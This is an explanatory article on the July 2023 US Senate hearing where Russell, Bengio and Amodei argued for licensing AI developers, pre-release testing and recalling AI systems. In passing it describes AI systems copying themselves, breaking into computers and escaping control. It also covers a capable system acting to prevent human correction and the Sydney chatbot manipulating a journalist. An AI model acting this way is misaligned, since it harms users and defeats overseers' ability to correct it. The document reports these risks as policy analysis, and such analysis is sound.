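# The July 2023 US Senate testimony on licensing AI developers and recalling AI systems that break safety rules

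## The hearing of 25 July 2023 and how it came about

On 25 July 2023 three witnesses told a United States Senate subcommittee how they thought Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported a new federal agency and a licensing system, under which developers would need the government's permission to build or release certain AI systems. He also proposed banning a list of behaviors for all AI systems, requiring any system that shows one to be taken off the market, and requiring developers to build in a working shutdown mechanism and use it when set conditions occur. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also asked for licenses, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for safety tests that new systems must pass before public release.

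The hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", was part of a series that Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It lasted a little over two hours, according to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal remarked that many senators were still flying back to Washington that afternoon. Congress has not passed a law licensing AI developers since the hearing.

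### From a hearing to a law

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law consisted of eleven members of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In a hearing, the subcommittee can put witnesses under oath, question them in public and add documents to the record, as Senator Josh Hawley did that day with a newspaper article about the Kenyan contractors who screened violent text for ChatGPT. It cannot make law or order a company to do anything, and presenting a proposal as testimony gives it no legal force. Lawmakers can, however, use the testimony to write legislation, and Blumenthal told the witnesses that he wanted the session to yield "real laws, enforceable laws".

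Several steps separate testimony from a law. Senators may first publish a legislative framework, a non-binding outline of what a law should contain, as Blumenthal and Hawley did in September 2023. One or more senators then introduce a bill, which is a full legal text, and it goes to the committee that deals with its subject. The committee can amend the bill and vote to send it to the whole Senate, but most bills never get a committee vote. If the committee approves the bill, the majority leader decides whether the Senate takes it up. A simple majority is enough to pass a bill, but senators can prolong the debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a contested bill needs 60 supporters in practice. In July 2023 the Democrats and the independents who sat with them held 51 seats, so they needed at least nine Republican votes. The House of Representatives, then under Republican control,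 must pass the same text, and the President must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

The senators at the hearing knew how often proposals stall before becoming law. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced one bill following hearings, on the narrower question of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Witnesses had told them that the shield should not cover AI, and their bill would exclude it. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, had said in May that the committee had just unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, a problem that had waited almost two decades for action. Those votes only moved the bills out of committee. Hawley complained in July that he had heard plenty of talk about regulating large technology companies but had seen "absolutely zero movement"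 to bring meaningful legislation to the Senate floor.

### Altman's proposal and the White House commitments

The industry brought licensing into the discussion. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the same subcommittee, and thirteen senators attended. The transcript is a separate volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening statement Altman suggested the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for AI models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license, and asked whether an agency should be able to take a developer's license away. Altman said it should.

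Altman became more specific when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. He wanted Congress to set up an agency that would license every project whose models exceeded a set level of capability, and that could withdraw the license. He also wanted safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, Altman said the easiest measure would be the computing power that goes into a model, and a better but harder one would be what the model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He thought the scheme was needed for the far more capable systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023.

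Durbin could not recall another time when large companies had come to the Senate and pleaded for regulation. One reason for suspicion is that a license is relatively more expensive for a small company than for a large one. Altman himself warned of this and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, called the danger regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the firms it oversees. Altman also saw an advantage in having few leading companies, since the government would have fewer to watch. But two years later he urged another Senate committee to take a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*.

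Not everyone at the May hearing agreed about licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular risky uses of AI, enforced largely by existing regulators. When Graham pressed her on whether some AI tools should need a license, she said only "some of them, potentially, yes". Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought that industries usually come to control the agencies that regulate them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" But the AI principles he published in June included both a licensing regime and the right to sue, according to Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), a preview from the morning of the July hearing.

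The White House meanwhile took a quicker route that needed no vote in Congress. On 21 July, four days before Russell testified, it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to do security testing before release, share information about risks, and spend money on cybersecurity (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The testing promise, reproduced in the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), covers "internal and external red-teaming", which means attacking or misusing a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

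Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Both words are fair, because the wording left a lot of room and no penalty applied to a company that broke its promise. Near the end of the hearing, he gave an example he got from Amodei. Anthropic had spent months with leading biosecurity experts testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, while another company had used graduate students for the same task. Either exercise would count as red-teaming. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, the written version of his testimony, objected that the companies had named several kinds of unacceptable behavior by AI systems but promised only to "give significant attention" to them. He wanted any system that behaved in such a way taken off the market.

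### The witnesses and the senators

The three witnesses came from different backgrounds, but all had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. His testimony concentrated on biology. Certain steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that textbooks and search engines don't provide, and Anthropic had found in a study that the AI tools of 2023 could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that the tools would fill in every missing step within two or three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of AI chips, to require testing and auditing of new models, and to pay for research on testing itself, because without good measurement, he said, regulation would be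 a rubber stamp. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one took on the job.

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the research institute Mila, had contributed to deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. ChatGPT had led him to revise his forecast for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. Besides licenses, he wanted heavy spending on safety research and on defenses against AI systems that escape control, since he expected some people to ignore any regulation. He told Blumenthal that the right rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not show how he had reached that number, and it is best read as a sign of how much he thought regulation could do.

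Russell directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. By the time of the hearing, he had worked in AI for more than forty years and had advised the European Union on drafting its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk.

The official record lists five senators as present. Blumenthal and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, did most of the questioning and kept returning to enforcement. Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked no questions. Much of the afternoon had little to do with licensing. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about faked election advertisements and scams that imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and about musicians whose songs AI companies use for training. She also asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. Hawley spent a good part of his second round on what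 a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips.

### Machines with unknown goals

Russell's proposals rest on his research, which for a decade had focused on how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Engineers usually give an AI system an objective and let it find ways to achieve it, which causes trouble when the objective leaves out something people care about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His everyday example was social media, where companies trained recommendation algorithms to maximize clicks. In his account, the algorithms learned to change users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The evidence for this was theoretical analysis and simulation, because the platforms had not let researchers run large experiments.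 A more capable system with a faulty objective would be harder to correct, since it could foresee human interference and act first to prevent it.

Russell thought large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, made the problem worse. An LLM learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The simplest language model only counts which word tends to follow which, and the text it generates hardly looks like English. A model that takes the previous three words into account writes grammatical sentences that drift off topic. Russell said in 2023 that ChatGPT took account of the previous 3,000 words, using a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer adjusts these parameters an enormous number of times to improve the predictions. The model then learns from sample conversations that paid workers have written, and after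 that from thousands of people who rank its answers. The ranking makes racist remarks and help with weapons less common but does not eliminate them.

Engineers call the result a black box. OpenAI's staff could look up every parameter, but no one could explain how those numbers together produced a given answer. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on the question by then, and Russell compared their work with neuroscience.

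He then argued that nobody knew what an LLM was trying to do. People choose words for a purpose, such as winning an argument, making a sale or persuading someone to marry them. A system that learns to imitate those choices may also pick up the purposes, and different conversations may trigger different ones. He pointed to a journalist's long conversation with "Sydney", an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot declared its love for the journalist, told him to leave his wife, and kept returning to the subject whenever he changed it.

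This is the most speculative part of the testimony. The Sydney conversation could have come from a model that had acquired a goal, but it could equally have come from a model that continued a love story because the text so far read like one. Russell wrote only that LLMs "may be forming their own objectives". His policy conclusion depends only on the fact that nobody could check whether they were. He had firmer evidence that good performance can mislead. His research group had found that an average human player could beat Go programs rated far above the world's best players by adopting an unusual but legal style. A regulator who had seen only the programs' ordinary games would have judged them unbeatable.

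The lack of understanding also limited the kinds of rule that Congress could write. A nuclear regulator can require builders to follow an approved design, but nobody knew of a safe design for LLMs. Russell also admitted that nobody could yet write a criterion that would forbid exactly those systems that threaten human existence. A rule about what a system does can be written without a known safe design or such a criterion, because anyone can observe that a chatbot has defamed a real person without knowing why it did so.

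### What was on the table before Russell spoke

Blumenthal opened the hearing by listing rules on which he saw the two parties starting to agree. He wanted licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, and outside testing and auditing, preferably by a new government body that would also fund research into defenses. He also wanted the law to limit certain uses of AI, in elections and in nuclear warfare, and to require transparency, including labels on AI-generated content and access to data for researchers.

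Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and he feared a world in which "one or two or three corporations that are basically governments unto themselves" control AI. He questioned Amodei closely about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. Hawley did not raise this fear as an objection to licensing at the hearing, but a license that only a few companies can obtain would strengthen the companies he feared. Blumenthal shared some of his distrust. He said that agencies often become captive to industry, and he wanted citizens to be able to sue as a check on them.

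Russell said he supported the outside testing, licensing, national agency and international body that the committee had already discussed. He then proposed "some more ways" to fix things: the behavior rules, the recall, the shutdown mechanism, a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. Blumenthal's list did not include the first three. The limits Blumenthal had in mind applied to uses, so they would bind the people using an AI system, whereas Russell's behavior rules concern what the system does, whoever is using it.

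The ideas had precedents. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the May hearing, Marcus had asked for an agency with the authority "to call things back" after release, and Altman had proposed testing whether models can copy themselves. Russell acknowledged taking the shutdown duty from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had drawn up in 2018. His contribution was to connect these ideas. Under his proposal, a particular behavior would trigger removal, and the system would stay off the market until its developer could show that the behavior would not recur. A company that could not explain its own system might then go out of business, and he thought this would push money into understanding AI faster than any government research budget could.

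Towards the end, Hawley asked each witness for the one or two things Congress should do at once, and none of them mentioned licenses. Russell chose an agency and the removal of systems that break the rules. Bengio endorsed both and asked for as much investment in safety as in making AI more capable. Amodei chose testing and auditing, and wanted both in place by 2025 or 2026 because of the biological risk.

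## Licensing AI developers and testing systems before release

Licensing, registration, testing and a new agency are four separate measures, though the senators and witnesses spoke of them almost as if they were one proposal. Congress could adopt any of them without the others. Its choice would decide whether an official could stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model or would only learn about the release.

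### Four separate measures

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2024) describes licensing as authorizing people to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. A licensing law for AI would therefore ban building or releasing certain systems without a license, which officials could grant to applicants who meet the law's conditions. Officials could also refuse an application, attach conditions to a license or withdraw it later.

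The law can license a company, much as a state licenses a doctor, or a single product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses each vaccine. The manufacturer submits its studies and a draft label, waits for the review and sometimes undergoes an inspection. A company license can keep out a reckless developer, but it does not establish that the company's next model is safe. Under product licensing, regulators examine each model, and anyone can apply.

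Under a registration system, a developer must file accurate information with the government in order to operate, but officials can't reject a complete filing because they dislike the project. American law treats people who work for foreign governments this way. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to do that work, and a willful violation can bring five years in prison, but the department does not approve or reject them. Some systems called registration are licenses in practice. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before deciding whether to "register" it.

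A testing rule bars a company from releasing a model until the model passes set tests, and somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. If a government official must approve the results, the rule works like a product license. If the company runs the tests and certifies the result itself, the government can only punish a false certificate afterwards.

Creating an agency determines who writes the rules, hires the inspectors and takes the blame for mistakes, but it places no duty on any company. Existing agencies could issue AI licenses, and a new agency might only collect reports.

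### What Russell, Bengio and Amodei each asked for

Russell called licensing providers and registering "regulated objects" a prerequisite for effective regulation. These objects were hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. He did not explain why these steps came first, but his other proposals make the reason fairly clear. An agency cannot order a system off the market if it does not know that the system exists or who is responsible for it, and a company that could lose its license has a reason to obey the order.

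Russell compared AI with restaurants to answer the expected complaint that permits stifle business. A new American restaurant needs about ten permits, and the government requires training for every employee, yet about 50,000 restaurants open each year. This is good evidence that an industry of small firms can survive a lot of paperwork, but weaker evidence about AI. A health inspector knows which temperature keeps chicken safe and can check it with a thermometer, whereas Russell had no such criterion for the most dangerous AI systems. Inspectors could use his license to establish who a company is, what machines it has and whether it follows the behavior rules, but not to certify that a model is safe.

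He gave four reasons for a new agency. It would bring AI expertise into the federal government. It could write rules faster than Congress passes bills. He pointed to the European Union, which had to add a new section on large language models to its AI Act because the drafters had not foreseen them. A single agency would also make it easier for the United States to coordinate with other countries, which would be difficult if several agencies and committees shared responsibility for AI. Finally, Congress would have to create the agency eventually, since AI would become a growing part of the economy.

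The argument about speed is the strongest of these, because it holds even if AI grows more slowly than Russell expected. But it relies on Congress handing over broad powers, which has become harder since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would now have to spell out an AI agency's powers in more detail, and such detail goes out of date.

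In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) compared access to powerful AI systems with flying a passenger jet or holding a security clearance, which the authorities allow only for a few people chosen for their skill and trustworthiness. He therefore wanted licenses for individuals as well as companies. License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, and would have to let independent auditors check their work. Developers would also register any advanced system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Only license holders could have the source code and parameters of the most capable models.

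Some of his requests went beyond licensing. He wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities, and more scrutiny for AI than the drug, transport or nuclear industries face. He also suggested banning or setting strict requirements for methods that might lead a system to form its own goals, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. His example was reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which OpenAI had already used to refine ChatGPT and developers now use much more heavily.

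Bengio said at the end of the hearing that he wanted a single agency because nobody knew what the rules should be one, two or three years later, so nobody could write them all into a law. He also said that ten agencies might each do useful work, but the country needed one voice in talks with other governments. In his written testimony, he gave the example of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have stated broad aims and left regulators to fill in the details. The bill lapsed when the Canadian parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

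In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wanted new models to pass a battery of tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, with outside testers and government security experts taking part. He did not ask for licenses. The first tests would check whether a model could help with biological, cyber and radiological attacks. Others could cover bias, privacy, child safety, copyright and a system's capacity to escape control. Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI models, warned that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

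Amodei doubted that the tests of 2023 were good enough. Developers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviors without releasing it widely, and wide release created the danger. He warned that an agency with full legal powers but a poor test would be a rubber stamp, approving dangerous models and giving the public false confidence in them. When Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that they needed a high level of expertise, but he thought it more important that the tests could change. He gave the example of regulators a few years after the invention of flight, who would have to keep updating their tests as they learned why planes crash.

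He would accept any agency that could start soon, but his written testimony proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, the federal measurement laboratory, has no general power to keep products off the market. Either Congress would have to give it that power, or another body would have to act on its results.

### One model under three sets of rules

If a company wanted to build and release a new general-purpose model, the three proposals would work roughly as follows, though the testimony, particularly Russell's, leaves gaps.

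| Stage | Russell | Bengio | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company needs a provider's license. It registers its hardware and possibly the training run. | The company and the people with access need licenses. The company documents its safety analysis and registers a system above the computing threshold. | The company needs no permission, but must meet cybersecurity standards for storing its models. |
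| During training | He proposed no separate approval. | The company keeps its safety records up to date, and auditors can check them. | The company tests the model at regular checkpoints and deals with any dangers before going on. |
| Before release | The company must show that the model meets the safety requirements. | Independent auditors evaluate the model. The law bans a powerful system that is not convincingly safe. | The model must pass the full battery of tests, some of them run by outsiders. |

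Suppose the model behaves well but occasionally gives correct help with one difficult step in making a pathogen. Under Russell's rules, the company should not release it, since he considered guidance on biological weapons unacceptable whatever else the system could do. Under Bengio's rules, doubt about the model's safety would count against the company, which would have to convince the regulator that the model was safe. Under Amodei's rules, the outcome would depend on the pass mark, which nobody had set. A regulator might reasonably ask how much the help adds to what a trained biologist already knows, and two competent testers could disagree about the answer.

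The proposals differ even more for a newcomer. Amodei's would let anyone build a model and submit it for testing, while Bengio's would let the government refuse permission to a company, or a single engineer, before training began. They differ less at release, because a company that may not sell its model until it passes mandatory tests needs permission in practice, whether or not the law calls it a license.

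### The argument for licensing

The fullest argument for licensing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the same month as the hearing, and Bengio linked to it in his testimony. The paper is about highly capable general models that could threaten public safety on a large scale. Its 24 contributors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

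They began with three difficulties. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and does not notice. Once the public can use a model, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse. And models spread, because thieves can steal them, competitors can reproduce them and some developers publish them. Fines come only after a company breaks a rule, which is too late if the harm is very large or the model has already spread. Licensing moves the decision to a time when the government can still prevent the harm. Regulation of aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking follows the same principle.

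Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a license to release a model from a license to develop one. A release license, which resembles drug approval, does not cover a model that is stolen before release or one that the company uses only for its own research. A development license would cover both, and could require the company to protect the model against theft and to assess the risks before training starts. Licensing at this stage is less common but has precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must accept security checks and inspections.

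They were more cautious than Bengio. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate. For the models of 2023, it might be too heavy a burden. They first wanted agreed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and government investment in expertise. Russell would have licensed providers straight away, so the disagreement is about whether a government should set up a licensing system before it knows exactly what to check. Waiting would let officials license against tested standards, but a company may develop dangerous capabilities while Congress is still debating. Amodei expected such capabilities in biology within two or three years.

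Licensing also had supporters outside the industry. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had told senators that the country needed a licensing regime with security guarantees before release. Anderljung and colleagues cited polls that found 52 percent support for advance approval of certain AI systems in January 2022 and 70 percent in a later April survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth organization Encode Justice, backed a tiered federal scheme similar to the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that autumn. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a full design for approval regulation, on the grounds that no earlier work had combined a detailed scheme with an assessment of whether it would work.

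### Can a government enforce it?

Six weeks before the hearing, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the people a license is meant to stop would not apply for one. A government could look for them by making data centers report customers who use very large amounts of computing power. But the amount a developer needs for a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the best open language models at the time, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, and they put the cost at under $1 million. The rental prices they quote give a range of roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million, which is still within reach of many organizations. They concluded that licensing would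 gain governments a few years at most, unless they adopted increasingly drastic surveillance.

A delay of a few years might be worthwhile, because the defenses that Bengio wanted against escaped AI systems would take years to build. Falling costs also do more to spread existing abilities than new ones. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable model in any given year, and licensing could cover them even if it missed developers three years behind. The objection about falling costs is strongest against a fixed threshold meant to keep a particular ability out of circulation permanently.

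Guha and colleagues found problems with the threshold itself. Legislators like to measure computing power because it is easy to count, but researchers had shown that better methods could give a small model some of the abilities of a large one. Developers can also improve a model after release through further training, better instructions or connections to other software, so a model below the threshold when inspected may exceed it a month later. A benchmark threshold, which relies on test scores, can be manipulated in either direction. A model may score well because its training data contained the questions, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation can make a model fail. Nvidia responded to American export controls in a similar way, designing slower chips for China that fell just below the limit.

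Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes licensing as especially insufficient if it covers only efforts above a certain scale, as Altman had suggested in May. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous systems, but also thousands of harmless ones. When Guha and colleagues wrote, the Hugging Face website, where developers share models, held more than 120,000. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their own definition was too imprecise for a law, and suggested computing power as a starting point that regulators would refine. Using computing power to decide which models to examine, and then examining what those models can do, seems the best available answer, though it requires a regulator able to carry out the examinations.

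Officials often fail at much simpler tasks. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must report their results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the rules, and regulators punished no one, although the law allowed fines of thousands of dollars a day. An AI registry would be harder to police, because officials would need a thorough audit to check whether a developer had described its model accurately.

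The comparison with drug approval, which supporters of licensing like, also has limits. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell identified several areas where FDA-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. One, listed by Carpenter (2024) in the summary of the paper, is that it is hard to say what the product is. A pill stays the same after approval, while a model changes with every update and every program that a customer attaches to it. Another is that the harms are too uncertain for regulators to assign them probabilities, whereas a drug trial is designed to measure a known kind of risk in a known kind of patient.

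For such reasons, Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommended two measures that require less of the government: a duty to report harmful incidents, and audits by outside firms under government oversight. Blumenthal asked the witnesses about incident reports, citing the system for aircraft accidents, and all three agreed that AI companies should have to file them. The government would learn a lot about ordinary failures from reports and audits, but they would not help against the harm the witnesses feared most, one so large that the first report would come too late. Audits before release would help more, but auditors would need the reliable tests that Amodei said were missing.

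### Who benefits from a license

The other main objection is that licensing would concentrate power as well as profit in a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that if only a few licensed companies could build the best models, thousands of apps would depend on the same model, and attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them. A job applicant could get the same rejection from every employer that used the same screening tool. A few developers would decide what chatbots may say and might influence the opinions of millions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the companies' lobbying for licenses as an early form of regulatory capture.

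This seems to conflict with their claim that nobody could enforce a license, because a license that developers can easily ignore does little to protect the big companies. Both claims can still be true if some developers obey the law and others don't. A start-up or university that obeys would have to stop, while a criminal group or foreign laboratory would carry on. The license would then remove honest competitors and leave the dangerous ones, which is a more serious objection than either claim alone.

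Anderljung and colleagues, who support licensing, wrote that regulation can strengthen established companies and that regulators who lack expertise are easier to capture. They suggested subsidizing small developers, consulting a wide range of groups, rotating staff, and requiring officials to wait before working for companies they regulated. Bengio wanted to require a substantial fraction of licensed organizations to spread the benefits through public funding or public goals. These proposals do not address the gap in resources between AI companies and government. Russell cited an estimate that eight organizations raised $20 billion for general-purpose AI in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period. An agency that cannot hire people who understand the models will have to rely on what the companies tell it, even if everyone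 involved is honest.

Blumenthal's own check on regulatory capture was the right to sue, and the witnesses nodded when he asked them to endorse it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. A captured agency cannot stop a lawsuit, so a company would have to worry about judges and anyone it harmed, as well as the officials it had befriended. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that a friendly regulator never requested.

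A lawsuit normally needs a victim who can show that a particular company caused an injury. People can do this when a chatbot defames them or gives them dangerous medical advice, but not when the harm is still only a risk. The right to sue also helps if the agency is too lenient with big companies, but not if it rejects a small developer's application because big companies helped write the standards. For that, the law would need to provide a quick appeal against refusals and some support for applicants who cannot afford the tests. Congress would also have to say whether a license protects its holder in court. If it did, a lenient agency could shield companies from the lawsuits that Blumenthal wanted.

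### Models that anyone can download

Licensing affects open-weight models most, because their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter a copy. Blumenthal asked about these models in his last question. He and Hawley had written to Meta about its model LLaMA, whose first version had leaked, and he mentioned that a group had adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of people without their consent.

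Amodei explained why models with published parameters are harder to regulate. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, change its behavior and cut off abusive users, but it can do none of this once it publishes the parameters. He did not object to small or medium-sized open models, and he thought the risks of those already published were fairly limited. He was concerned about the trend, as companies were spending tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on larger models and releasing them the same way. He thought advocates of open release should bear the burden of showing how to publish a model whose safeguards are hard to remove.

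Bengio told the senators that he had supported open source throughout his career, but he wanted governments to prevent the release of more large pretrained models, which very few companies could produce at the time. Training one might cost $100 million, but a person who downloads it can adapt it to a harmful purpose for very little money. He wanted the government to define what counts as dangerous, because the companies that had made promises at the White House probably disagreed about it. He also asked for ethics boards like those in medicine, because university researchers publish code that a rich bad actor could scale up. His proposed license would effectively ban publishing the most capable models by restricting them to approved organizations.

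Russell preferred liability. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to collect too much of it, he said, nobody would think the label excused the company when someone made a bomb. He wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it and the people who released that model. Liability would leave publication legal but expensive for a careless company. It would do little to deter a university group or a volunteer project, which might have no money to pay damages.

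Nobody on the panel spoke for the developers of open models, who have a serious case. Guha and colleagues pointed out that much of what the public knows about large models comes from research on open ones, so a rule that burdened these researchers could leave the government knowing less. Kapoor and Narayanan drew on experience in computer security, where openness has generally exposed flaws faster than secrecy. Openness works well for software because users can install a repaired version, but it works less well for a model with a dangerous ability, since people who want that ability will keep the old copy.

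Testing before release matters more for an open model than for any other, because a regulator cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded. If a regulator makes a mistake about a model that runs on a company's servers, it can order the company to change the model or switch it off. A fair test of an open model would also have to include deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards, because users will certainly try, and a model may pass in its published form but fail after a few days of further training.

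### The debate since 2024

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examined the main constitutional objections to licensing AI developers and found no absolute barrier. The First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some extent, but Congress could still regulate them. Claims that licensing violated equal protection or took away a fundamental liberty would have little chance. Procedure is more of a problem. The government must follow fair procedures before it takes away something to which a person has a right, so it has to say clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. For example, a company that has spent a billion dollars on training might have that interest when it applies for a release license, or only once it holds one. The answer affects how quickly an agency could withdraw a license in an emergency.

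Federal policy has since moved away from compulsory approval. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for leading AI companies to share their models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation, the order expressly rules out interpreting it to authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying that he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Under the order, a company does not need the evaluators' approval to release a model, even if they test it and find that it can help with a pathogen.

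## The behaviors Russell said no AI system may show

In his written testimony, Russell called four behaviors by AI systems unacceptable: copying themselves, breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real people. He also suggested a rule against revealing secrets accidentally included in a system's training data. In his much shorter opening statement, as recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he left out secrets and chemical weapons, and mentioned copying and break-ins only as events that should trigger the shutdown mechanism.

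In writing, he put several other rules under a separate heading. They concern what people may build and how they may use it.

| Rule | Written testimony | Opening statement |
|---|---|---|
| No copying itself | Unacceptable behavior | Trigger for shutdown |
| No breaking into other computers | Unacceptable behavior | Trigger for shutdown |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | Unacceptable behavior (biological and chemical) | Ground for recall (biological only) |
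| No defaming real people | Unacceptable behavior | Ground for recall |
| No revealing secrets from training data | Possible further rule | Absent |
| No algorithm that can decide to kill | Separate rule | Separate rule, "particularly when attached to nuclear weapons" |
| Right to know whether one is dealing with a machine | Separate rule | Separate rule |
| No showing real people in fictitious events | Separate rule, except for good-faith satire | Absent |

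The harms on Russell's list are very different. He named self-copying and breaking into other computers from the point of view of technical AI safety, because they affect whether people can keep control. A system that has copied itself to other machines keeps running when one is switched off, and breaking into computers gives it more places to put copies. Neither act necessarily injures anyone at the time. Defamation, which he named for the sake of the American public, immediately injures an identifiable person. Yet a chatbot that libeled a mayor and a program that spread across the internet would both be removed from the market.

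Russell returned to secrets when Senator Blackburn asked about privacy. An employee who asks a chatbot for help with an internal matter has to tell it about the company's business. If the developer then trains the next version on that conversation, a competitor could learn about the business by asking the chatbot. Russell wanted systems that were guaranteed to forget each conversation completely, which computer scientists call "oblivious". This would keep the secret out of the training data, whereas the rule in his written testimony would apply only after the system had revealed it.

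### Rules for people who build and use machines

Russell wanted to ban algorithms that can decide to kill human beings. He acknowledged that the issue had arisen in the military, which other committees oversee, but thought it mattered for civilians too. His example was a door camera fitted with a weapon to deter intruders. The simplest rule, he wrote, would be that no computer may control a physical device designed to cause physical harm. This rule is easy to understand but far too broad as written, since it would also cover a guided missile that a soldier has aimed and fired.

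Russell expected more progress on nuclear weapons than on autonomous weapons in general, because the United States and China had both stated that AI should not take part in a decision to launch. In January 2025 he told reporters that the two countries had agreed on this (Gu, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, 2025). Efforts to ban autonomous weapons more broadly have moved more slowly. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging states to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

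Russell proposed an "absolute" right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, so a company could not justify hiding its use of a machine by saying its customers preferred not to be told. He also thought people might need better ways to prove their identity online, to make them harder to impersonate.

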